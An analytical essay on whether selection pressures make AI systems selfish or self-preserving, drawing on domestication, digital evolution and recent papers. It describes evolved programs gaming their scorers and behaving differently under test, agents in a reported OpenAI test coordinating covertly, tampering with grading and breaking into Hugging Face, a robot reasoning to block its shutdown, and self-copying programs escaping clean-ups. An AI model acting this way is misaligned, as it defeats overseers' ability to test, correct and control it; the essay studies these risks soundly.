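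In the family cages, a bird's neighbours were relatives whose weights counted towards its own score, so injuring them lowered that score. Muir and colleagues calculate that a breeder would get close to the best possible result by basing only 20% of the criterion on the group's performance.

### Foxes selected for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev, later joined and succeeded by Lyudmila Trut, began breeding silver foxes on one criterion, their behaviour toward people. In each generation the breeders kept the least fearful and least aggressive animals. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* reports that the tame line also developed many of the bodily traits that distinguish domestic animals from wild ones, such as patchy coats, floppy ears and curly tails. *Being a Dog* also reports a steep drop in the stress hormone cortisol.

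Lord and colleagues argued in a 2019–2020 paper that farmed foxes had already changed substantially before Belyaev started, challenging the standard use of his foxes as proof that selecting for one behaviour changes the whole animal. His founding foxes were farmed, not wild, and according to *Being a Dog* they came from a Canadian population that breeders had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* supports Lord and colleagues' argument. It found that the skulls of tame and unselected farm foxes both differed more from those of wild foxes than from each other, though the samples were small and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

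The general pattern is also less consistent than the fox story suggests. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that most domesticated mammals show only some of the expected traits, and *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes those traits to changes in how the animals reproduce. A breeder can attribute a by-product to the selection criterion only by comparing the selected line with unselected animals from the same stock, and for the skulls, the difference between those groups is the smaller of the two.

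The criticism concerns the foxes' bodies and does not dispute that they are tame. It is less clear what their tameness consists of. *Shared reproductive disruption* lists several accounts of tameness in domestic animals, including reduced fear, stronger social attachment, and generally duller senses, which make an animal notice fewer threats. A breeder who scored only how a fox behaved when approached would keep foxes that were tame for any of these reasons.

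### Programs that meet the score

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of evolved programs that surprised the people running them. One account concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution and uses the number of tests passed as fitness. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. It evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring program treated the missing answers as a perfect match, so the variant and all its peers received full marks.

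Selection can also produce organisms that behave differently when tested. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to keep a population from evolving faster replication. At every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication speed in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the ordinary environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication speeds along each line of descent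 in the ordinary environment.

These organisms behaved differently when tested, though they had no concept of being tested. Eliminating variants that misbehave under observation also favours those that misbehave only when unobserved, whether or not they can reason. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows what selection can do but not how often it does so. They judge that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between the intended criterion and the actual one.

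*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) begins with a larger recent case, a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents each received a hacking task in an isolated environment. The agents discovered a software registry they could all reach and used it as a message board. About 700 later took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. They also found refusals, and cases in which agents helped without benefiting themselves. Brennan and colleagues ask what selection would do to agents that have to choose between finishing a task and observing a rule, but they do not claim that selection caused the behavior in the test.

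### When every copy faces the same judgment

In this model, an assistant might be asked to share a document. Sending it completes the task, and withholding it follows a rule of conduct. The agent's copies form a lineage. In each generation, every copy faces the same choice, and a share f of them send the document. The environment then rewards either sending or withholding, and it rewards the same action for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the others leave none.

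Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest, and let m be 2. A lineage that commits every copy to the task doubles in each task generation and dies out in the first conduct generation, which arrives after five generations on average. A lineage that commits 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to conduct grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 in each task generation and shrinks by a factor of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in each conduct generation. Over ten typical generations, eight rewarding the task and two rewarding conduct, it grows by a factor of 6.9.

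| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a given copy is rewarded | Size after 8 task and 2 conduct generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 74% | 4.4 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. The 80/20 mix succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. But a lineage's growth multiplies across generations, so a single generation in which no copy reproduces ends it. Brennan and colleagues prove that long-run growth is highest when the mix matches the frequencies with which the environment rewards each action. The same rule applies to gamblers who divide their whole stake among the possible outcomes of a repeated bet.

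The growth that any other mix gives up is a quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the frequency of task rewards, it is

growth lost per generation = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

For each outcome, the formula divides how often it happens by the share of copies prepared for it, takes the logarithm of that ratio, and weights it by how often the outcome happens. The total is the lineage's loss. It is zero when the shares match the frequencies, small when they differ slightly, and infinite when no copies are prepared for an outcome that does happen. In the example, a 90/10 mix has a loss of 0.044, so after 100 generations that lineage is only about 1% as large as one that matched.

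The result applies to strict rules as well as compromises. If humans never reward sending a certain document, p is 0 and the fastest-growing lineage never sends it. If humans are divided on whether to reward sending it, some members of that lineage send it and others don't.

All the copies in the 80/20 case carry the same policy, so those that withhold the document are no more considerate than the rest. The split works as insurance. It is also not the mix that people would approve of most often. If the rewards are human verdicts, people reject 32% of the matching lineage's actions and 20% of the task-only lineage's. The model shows that selection can preserve rule-following that leaves the average copy worse off, provided a shared verdict sometimes goes against everyone who ignored the rule.

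### Three ways of choosing between task and conduct

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies. One, the task-only policy, always completes the task. Selection favours this policy in what they call a sandbox, a training environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task got done. But a lineage with this policy soon dies out among humans who sometimes reward conduct.

A fixed-weight policy weighs the task against conduct. It chooses the task with probability σ(θ₁u₁ − θ₂u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the stakes for task and conduct, θ₁ and θ₂ are weights that the designer sets once, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. This policy survives because it never puts all its copies on one action. But if θ₁ is above zero, a large enough u₁ will outweigh any rule, so the agent will almost certainly send the forbidden document once the request is urgent enough.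 Setting θ₁ to zero removes that weakness, but the agent then never chooses the task more than half the time, even where people nearly always want it done.

A learned policy keeps a count for each situation. If the situation has come up n times and the environment rewarded the task k times, the share of copies that choose the task is

f = (α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β act as imaginary earlier observations for and against the task. Urgency does not appear in the formula, so raising the stakes cannot buy a violation in a situation the agent knows. Brennan and colleagues call this kind of learning socialization when humans supply the rewards. It does not even require learners. If a population contains many lineages with fixed mixes, spread out at the start in the right way, selection changes their proportions so that the population's average follows the same formula.

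The policies were tested in a simulated environment of 144 situations, in 60 of which humans never rewarded the task. The task-only lineage lasted 1.6 generations on average. The policy with the best possible fixed weights fell behind optimal growth by 0.074 per generation, or about 7%. In one group of forbidden situations, this policy would choose the task more than half the time once the stakes rose slightly above the highest value in the environment, so tests within the environment's range would not have revealed the behavior. After 20,000 generations, the learned policy's loss was 0.005.

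The learned policy overtook the fixed weights only after about 1,260 generations, or nine encounters with each situation. In a situation it has never met, it relies on its starting assumption, which with α and β both at 1 means choosing the task half the time. A smarter learner could draw on similar situations, but the model does not explain how it would recognize them. A reward model trained on human judgments can weigh the same objective differently in different situations, which the fixed-weight policy cannot do, so the comparison is not evidence against single-number rewards in general.

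### How later training erodes learned conduct

An agent socialized by humans may then train further in a sandbox. Suppose it has met a forbidden situation 100 times, and humans rewarded it for obeying the rule every time. With α and β at 1, about 1% of its copies violate the rule. Each sandbox encounter with the situation adds one observation in favour of the task. After 10 such encounters about 10% of copies violate the rule, and after 100, half do.

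| Earlier encounters with human judgment | Sandbox encounters until half the copies violate | Sandbox encounters until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one randomly chosen copy per encounter. A hundred times as much socialization delays the reversal a hundredfold but the first violation only about ninefold. This is because the chance of a violation rises with each encounter, so the accumulated risk grows roughly with the square of the number of encounters. If the evaluator watches M copies at once, the first violation comes sooner by a factor of about √M in a deeply socialized lineage.

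This resistance depends on the learner remembering every verdict. Brennan and colleagues also modelled a learner that moves a tenth of the way toward each new verdict, so the influence of older ones fades. Seven sandbox encounters were enough to reverse its disposition, however long humans had trained it. This learner adapts faster when human standards change, but it stays socialized only while it keeps returning to human judgment.

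Small neural networks behaved similarly. Some learned to predict which action the environment would reward. One of these trained with replay, meaning it kept practising on its whole history alongside new examples. It came closer to the human frequencies than the counting rule did, and after 21 sandbox encounters per situation it violated the rules 12% of the time. Within four encounters, networks of the same kind without replay violated them more than 97% of the time.

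Another set of networks learned by reinforcement to repeat their own actions that had earned a reward. They moved toward always taking the more frequently rewarded action, which is best for a single copy but eventually fatal for the lineage. Both kinds of network received the same information from the same environment, so the difference came from what each was trained to do with it. A designer can therefore choose the right selection environment and still produce agents whose behavior does not suit it.

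### Building a rule in

A designer could avoid erosion by making the forbidden action unavailable. In the model, a prohibition is the limit of a learned policy as β goes to infinity, so no experience can shift it. The table follows one situation through 139 encounters with α = 1. It compares the case where humans never reward the task, as the designer assumes, with the case where they reward it 5% of the time.

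| Starting bias against the task | Designer right: expected violations by one monitored copy | Designer right: chance that 100 copies survive if one violation ends the deployment | Designer wrong: chance that 100 copies survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| β = 100 | 0.87 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| β = 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

A strong bias protects a single copy well, but 100 copies have 100 chances to break the rule at every encounter. If one violation is enough for a regulator to shut the whole system down, only a prohibition is safe. But if the designer has misjudged the rule, a prohibition ends the lineage the first time humans reward the forbidden action. A very strong bias is hardly better, because probably none of the 100 copies will have taken that action. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend prohibitions for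 particular situations where the designer is sure of the rule, and learning where human judgment is uncertain or may change.

The conclusion that a mistaken prohibition is fatal depends on the extreme assumption that a copy leaves no offspring if it refuses a rewarded task. A real assistant that wrongly declined one request in twenty would annoy its users, but they might well keep it. Brennan and colleagues work out a gentler version in which a wrongly refusing copy keeps half its offspring. Always refusing is then the best policy whenever humans reward the task in half of cases or fewer. A learner under these conditions could follow a strict rule and still give it up after enough evidence against it.

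### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The 80/20 result depends just as much on the all-or-nothing assumption. If a copy that breaks a rule keeps 10% of its offspring, the best share on the task rises from 80% to 89%. If it keeps 20%, the best share is 100% and rule-following disappears from the lineage, even though every violator still loses four-fifths of its offspring. A developer could make this change by replacing the deletion of rule-breaking agents with a heavy penalty, without expecting it to matter.

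All copies must also receive the same verdict. If each copy serves a different user and the users judge independently, a large lineage never loses every copy at once, so always choosing the task is optimal. If the copies receive a common verdict in half of all generations, the best share of task choices is 88%, and if they do so in a tenth of generations, it is 97%. A single platform-wide rule would therefore preserve conduct that the separate opinions of a million customers would not, even if the task were approved equally often in both cases.

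Brennan and colleagues list further limits. The agent can only act or refuse, and cannot ask for clarification. The reward frequencies reflect whoever does the judging, so they may be unrepresentative or wrong. The networks were small, and it is still unknown whether language models behave this way. They propose an experiment in which a language model would learn from human verdicts, move to a sandbox, and then face stakes higher than any in its training.

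The model also assumes that each verdict is accurate and that the agents can't influence it. It therefore doesn't cover GenProg's file-deleting variant, Ofria's organisms, or much of what the agents did in the OpenAI test. If agents can alter the record of their behaviour, the environment rewards a good record, and a learner that faithfully matches its environment will learn to produce one.

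## Whether selection must produce self-preservation and selfishness

In 2004, Jurvetson asked whether anyone could evolve an intelligence without a survival instinct. People who doubt it give three reasons. One is that selection favours whatever gets copied, which seems to favour things that look after themselves. Another is that evolution gave animals an urge to stay alive and might do the same for programs. The third, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that any agent with a goal has a reason to keep running until it reaches that goal.

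### What copying guarantees

Selection by definition favours whatever gets copied. Biologists who call genes "selfish" mean only this, and it is as true of lapdogs as of wolves. *The Selfish Machine* points out that someone could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating breeders into copying them by making the dogs irresistibly cute. The description isn't false, but we can't tell from it whether a spaniel is selfish.

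*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed how much the two can differ. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic problems involving five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. In the other, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt, and an altered copy of a more profitable agent's prompt replaced its own.

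In the market that charged for tokens, the average agent began by writing 309 tokens per answer. At that rate it lost 209 units a round and would go bankrupt by the fifth round. By the last round the average had fallen to 160 tokens, a rate at which an agent would last until the seventeenth. The market did not reward or penalize accuracy, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because this model calculates better when it writes out its steps. Selection caused the fall, since a control population in which the experimenters replaced agents at random did not become less accurate. In the market that fined mistakes, accuracy rose to 94%.

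The lineages got better at surviving, but nothing suggests that the agents acquired a drive to survive. They had no memory, no feedback and no information that they could go bankrupt. One of the successful prompts read "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap and useless agents to the selfish AI systems that other writers predict, but stress that no agent was pursuing its own interest. Their market was extreme because customers never rejected a wrong answer.

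### When selection produces a survival drive

A survival drive spreads only if variants that have it leave more copies than variants that don't. Among animals they nearly always do, because an animal has to stay alive to breed and its behaviour affects whether it stays alive. Neither condition has to hold for a program. The foragers in the opening example run for a fixed time whatever they do, so one that tried to prolong its life would not leave more copies as a result.

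Selection favours self-preservation again once something can cut a run short. Suppose forager D, which normally collects eight units of food, has a 20% chance of meeting a hazard that stops it halfway. Its expected score is then 7.2. A cautious variant avoids the hazard but spends 5% of its time doing so, and scores 7.6. Selection for food alone now favours caution. If the chance of meeting the hazard fell below 10%, caution would lose more food than it saved. The drive that evolves might be only a proxy for self-preservation, such as an aversion to one kind of hazard. The score depends only on what the drive makes the forager do, so it leaves open whether the forager would feel anything.

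In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is an evolved trait that a designed mind need not have. Animals put themselves first because ancestors that did so left more descendants, but a designer who specifies a mind's goals directly does not have to repeat that selection process.

Half of this argument still holds if the mind is evolved. Selfishness still has a cause and is not simply part of being intelligent. But the argument no longer reassures, because an evolved mind has a history of selection, and someone has to find out whether that history rewarded putting oneself first. Muir's quail all came from selection for body weight, yet some lines injured their cage mates far less than others. Language models complicate the reassurance too, because they learn from text written by people who evolved and can reproduce selfishness without being selected for it.

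### Staying on as a means

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems will have a strong drive toward self-preservation "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". Self-preservation is the best-known example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, illustrated the point with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can do so only if it keeps working.

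Suppose a robot fetching coffee scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Blocking the switch raises its expected score from 0.9 to 1. It would prefer this even without a fear of death or a history of selection. It isn't selfish either, because it would let itself be crushed if that made the coffee more likely to arrive, and it has no reason to keep running after the delivery.

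The argument depends on several details. If blocking the switch carries a 15% risk of spilling the coffee, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. A designer can also weaken the reason to resist by changing what counts as success. If the robot also scores 1 when someone switches it off, it gains nothing by interfering, though a badly chosen score might give it a reason to get itself switched off. The reason to resist also grows with the length of the task, so a robot with one cup to deliver has much less to protect than one told to keep an office supplied with coffee for ten years.

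*Instrumental succession* objects that Omohundro's reasoning presupposes either some existing self-interest or a fixed final goal with an explicit utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. The coffee robot shows that the reasoning doesn't need self-interest. It does need a fixed goal, but only for as long as the plan lasts. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the related objection that the goals of programs are narrow and depend on context, and that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This is a fair description of a chatbot answering one question, but it fits less well when an agent spends hours on a task, as a reader pointed out in the comments, citing the break-in at Hugging Face.

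In tests, some AI systems have appeared to protect themselves, and *Instrumental succession* attributes this to imitation of human behaviour in the training data. Omohundro argues that agents protect themselves as a means to their goals. An imitator should resist shutdown when the situation resembles a story about a threatened machine, even if its task is already finished. An agent protecting itself as a means should resist only when shutdown would interfere with its task, whether or not the situation resembles such a story. Omohundro's argument would be less plausible if capable agents on long tasks routinely passed up easy and safe ways to avoid shutdown, even though they had not been trained to accept it.

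### Competition as the selector

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) combines the argument about means with one about copying. The biologist Richard Lewontin had identified three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, their traits are heritable, and some traits lead to more offspring than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three. He concludes that natural selection may then become a dominant force in AI development and that, because it tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

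Rules of conduct illustrate the mechanism. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and has some further options. It may seldom use them, but it wins when it does, and competitors copy it. Overseers who have found nothing wrong for months stop checking, and agents that keep themselves running and gather influence achieve more of their goals. One careful developer doesn't solve the problem, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete its own.

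*Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) presents a shorter version of the argument, in which self-preservation, deception and power-seeking are useful for "information propagation". The information that gets copied is the beneficiary, and it is selfish in the same sense as a spaniel's genes. To conclude that agents will put themselves first, the argument needs a further premise, that agents get copied because they look after themselves.

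Extra options help an agent only if it gets away with using them often enough. Suppose a company earns 10 each time its agent breaks the law, and loses 990 in fines and lost customers each time a breach is discovered. Competition then favours the unscrupulous agent if fewer than about 1% of breaches are discovered, and the law-abiding one otherwise. Hendrycks's argument therefore holds only if the people choosing between agents cannot see the misconduct that helps an agent win, or are willing to overlook it. It would be weakened if more scrupulous agents kept gaining customers from rivals that were just as capable and no more expensive, even as both took over more unsupervised work.

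### Domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* in reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. For a finer distinction they turn to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Some populations are textbook cases of natural selection and others are marginal ones. AI development differs from the textbook case in at least these respects:

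| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, undirected changes | Changes that engineers choose, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents in the previous generation | From many designs at once, including competitors' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and the dogs became meek and obedient. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions but produced the reverse of selfishness, as did Belyaev's selection of tame foxes. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological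 theory, but Boudry and Friederich answer that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems for killing while controlling every copy. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Competition can also favor safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because customers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that regulators will find AI harder than aircraft, because it has so many uses and its workings are so hard to understand. But breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics, although they made some harmful mistakes, such as new potato varieties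 that turned out to be poisonous.

All this assumes that breeders can recognize the trait they want to remove. Biting is easy to see in a dog, but an AI system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its intentions. Boudry and Friederich reply that the system would already have to be selfish to want to hide them, which makes the argument circular. They add that in a truly Darwinian version, deception would have to build up over many generations while the designers failed to select against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

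The charge of circularity fails because the coffee robot isn't selfish, yet it has a reason to conceal its plan for the switch. As for the other reply, Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his tests while he controlled which mutants survived. He eventually stopped them, but he could directly measure how fast they replicated, and nobody has an equally direct measure of selfishness in a language model. The domestication argument would be hard to defend if some selfish trait kept growing from one model to the next while developers were trying to remove it and still controlled all the copying.

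### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. The paper covers AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes breeder selection, where people control reproduction, from ecosystem selection, where nobody does.

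Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, is their example of an ecosystem. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, with no human-set score. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, followed by parasites of the parasites, though nothing in Tierra was intelligent. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without having a mind. An efficient self-copying system could harm people just by using up resources they need.

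Müller and colleagues then argue that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a self-copying program are loose on the internet. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies, but one copy in 10,000 carries a change that gives it a 50% chance of escaping. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 evasive ones remain. If these multiply back to a million, about 5% of the copies are evasive, up from 0.01%. Repeating the clean-up leaves about 950 ordinary copies and 24,000 evasive ones, so 96% of the survivors are evasive.

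The conclusion follows if survivors can multiply between clean-ups and their offspring inherit the change. If people make every copy, a system that evades one inspection does not spread until someone decides to copy it. In its summary, the institute therefore calls for centralized, absolute and complete human control of AI reproduction.

Their other argument is against comparing AI with domestic animals. People can control animals because people have greater cognitive ability, and breeding cattle for milk does not narrow that gap. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could undo the control that selection for docility depends on.

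Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability can grow without any wish to dominate, but it is a poor guide to systems that write software and deal with people, because a chess program can act only on the board.

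Both sides are making a claim about whether more capable variants also tend to be harder to control. If they do, selecting for capability will make the population harder to control, just as charging for tokens lowered accuracy in the simulated market. Selection for capability won't have this effect if the two traits are unrelated, and developers can also select for capability and controllability together. Boudry cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on alignment tests, and calls this "domestication working as advertised". This is some evidence against Müller and colleagues, but the same trend would appear if models had become better at recognizing tests.

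They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model, and platforms may favour versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders produced the traditional crop varieties and dog breeds, and that differing tastes make AI systems less likely to all become selfish in the same way. In his view, harmful systems would reflect their users' intentions, as cigarettes reflect those of tobacco companies.

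Differences in users' tastes protect only against traits that some users dislike. A trait that helps under nearly every criterion, such as a tendency for the agent to make itself hard to give up, could spread through all the lineages. This can happen without bad intentions, as in what Darwin called unconscious selection, where people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best without planning the result. A user who keeps going back to the most flattering assistant is selecting in the same way, which is somewhere between deliberate breeding and natural selection in an ecosystem.

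### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had made most of these objections by May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then condensed them into a commentary that PNAS published in July. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but argues that the April paper overstates how close it is. Müller and colleagues had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objects that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas humans have always controlled AI systems. Müller and colleagues had also described Zhang and colleagues' self-rewriting coding agents as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry correctly points out that humans chose the benchmarks that decide which of those agents have offspring.

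Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave threat is no reason to delay dealing with it. They also argue that people can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. The arithmetic supports this concern. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests with no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles a million similar tasks a day could fail about 300 times a day.

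On timing, the reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour but say that it makes an ecosystem possible. However, copying alone is not enough for evolution. Most computer viruses copy themselves very well but do not evolve, because nothing introduces heritable changes.

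In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders have always judged animals from the outside. That is true, but a hidden fault in one dog affects one household, while a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy. His stronger argument is that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it succeeds. A moth with false eyes on its wings, by contrast, deceives in the biological sense because the genes for the pattern spread when it works. Boudry's argument may hold for one conversation, but it fails for a line of models if developers keep the versions that score well with users and on tests, because a version that scored well by deception is then more likely to have successors.

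Boudry also doubts that AI systems which escaped human control would bring disaster. Computer viruses and antivirus programs have competed for decades without a permanent winner, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He grants that humans wiped out many large animals, but expects escaped systems to face well-behaved AI systems that are at least as capable. A reader of the earlier essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI system would also start with the dispositions its developers gave it, although the protection these provide would weaken with every generation of copying outside the developers' control.

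Boudry's argument depends on people continuing to decide which systems get copied. It would fail if a line of agents paid for its own computing, made altered copies of itself and persisted after its owners tried to remove it. Müller and colleagues' forecast depends on people losing some of that control, and on the loss becoming more likely as agents become more capable. The forecast would look much weaker if successive generations of more capable agents became easier to control, including in situations they could not recognize as tests, and if widely copied open models went years without starting a self-sustaining lineage.

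Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking for the change directly. They would assess whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist in later versions, what introduces variation, what selects among the variants, and what outside resources the system can reach. They would also require developers to record each system's descent. Zhang and colleagues' agents already meet several of these criteria, yet humans still control their breeding. The checklist should therefore also include whether anyone can stop the copying.

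## When selection favours helping others

Selection can favour agents that help others or refrain from harming them. Worker ants leave no offspring and spend their lives raising their queen's, and William Muir's hens stopped killing their cage mates. Biologists can predict fairly exactly when selection will favour agents that help others to their own disadvantage. Their theory, which researchers have tested on simulated robots and learning agents, predicts who will help whom but not whether the helper cares about the one it helps.

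### Two kinds of altruism

Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, regardless of motive. Psychological altruism means acting out of concern for others, and it can have any effect on fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains psychological altruism in terms of ultimate desires, which are desires for something for its own sake.

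Parental care shows the difference between psychological and evolutionary altruism. A mother who wants her child to be well for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but feeding the child is usually not evolutionary altruism, because it raises her own fitness. A worker ant is an evolutionary altruist because it gives up having offspring, but it presumably has no desires about anyone's welfare. Concern for others can therefore evolve where self-sacrifice cannot, and proof that selection favours self-sacrifice would not show that it also produces concern.

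The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that evolution probably gave people ultimate desires for the welfare of others, especially their children. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that their arguments leave room for selfish explanations. A father might feed a crying baby only because he finds the noise unpleasant. *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* defends the evolutionary case against Stich, and the dispute is still open. A father who cares about the baby's welfare would also feed it, so counting surviving children would not distinguish the two fathers unless the selfish one had another way to escape the noise.

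Two other philosophers, Piccinini and Schulz, also ask where a desire came from. If an agent learned to want another's welfare because helping brought it rewards, they still count it as an altruist, but a "non-classical" one. The practical question for a designer is whether that desire would last after the rewards stopped.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours evolutionary altruism. Suppose a rare gene makes foragers give food to a sibling. With each gift, the giver has 2 fewer offspring and the sibling, who is hungrier, has 6 more. An offspring has an even chance of inheriting the gene from a parent that carries it. After 100 gifts, the givers have 200 fewer offspring, 100 of which would have inherited the gene. The siblings have 600 more offspring. Half of the siblings carry the gene, so 300 of these offspring have a parent with the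 gene, and 150 inherit it. The gene therefore gains 50 copies overall, although every giver has fewer offspring.

If the same gifts went to cousins, only one recipient in eight would share the gene. The cousins' extra offspring would include about 37 copies, too few to make up for the 100 lost. Hamilton's rule gives the general condition:

r · b > c

Here c is the cost to the actor, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, r is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. If the cost is 2 and the benefit is 6, the gene spreads when r is above 1/3.

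The rule also follows from the Price equation, in which a trait spreads if it covaries with fitness. Let x be how much a forager helps and x′ how much its partner helps. If costs and benefits simply add up, then

fitness = baseline − c·x + b·x′

covariance of x with fitness = variance of x · (r·b − c)

where r is the covariance of x and x′ divided by the variance of x. In this version r measures how far helpers tend to have helpers as partners, beyond what chance would produce. If half the population carries the gene, so do half of all strangers, but r between strangers is still zero, because helping them benefits the rival gene just as much.

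Family ties are therefore only one way to satisfy the rule. Anything else that brings helpers together can satisfy it too, such as a gene that causes both helping and a preference for a particular feeding ground. Helpers also do not have to recognize their relatives. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will mostly feed its own young, a habit that cuckoos exploit.

### Testing the rule with robots

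Biologists can rarely measure b and c in wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) remarked in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that there had been few tests of Hamilton's rule. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided the measurement problem by evolving simulated robots and setting b and c themselves.

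Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a white wall. Whenever a robot delivered an item, its neural network decided whether to keep the reward or give it to the other seven in equal shares. The robot's 33 genes, which began with random values, set the network's 33 connections. Relatedness within a group was 1 for eight clones, 0 for unrelated robots, and about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for mixtures of clones. The experimenters combined these five levels with five cost-to-benefit ratios and evolved 20 separate populations under each combination for 500 generations.

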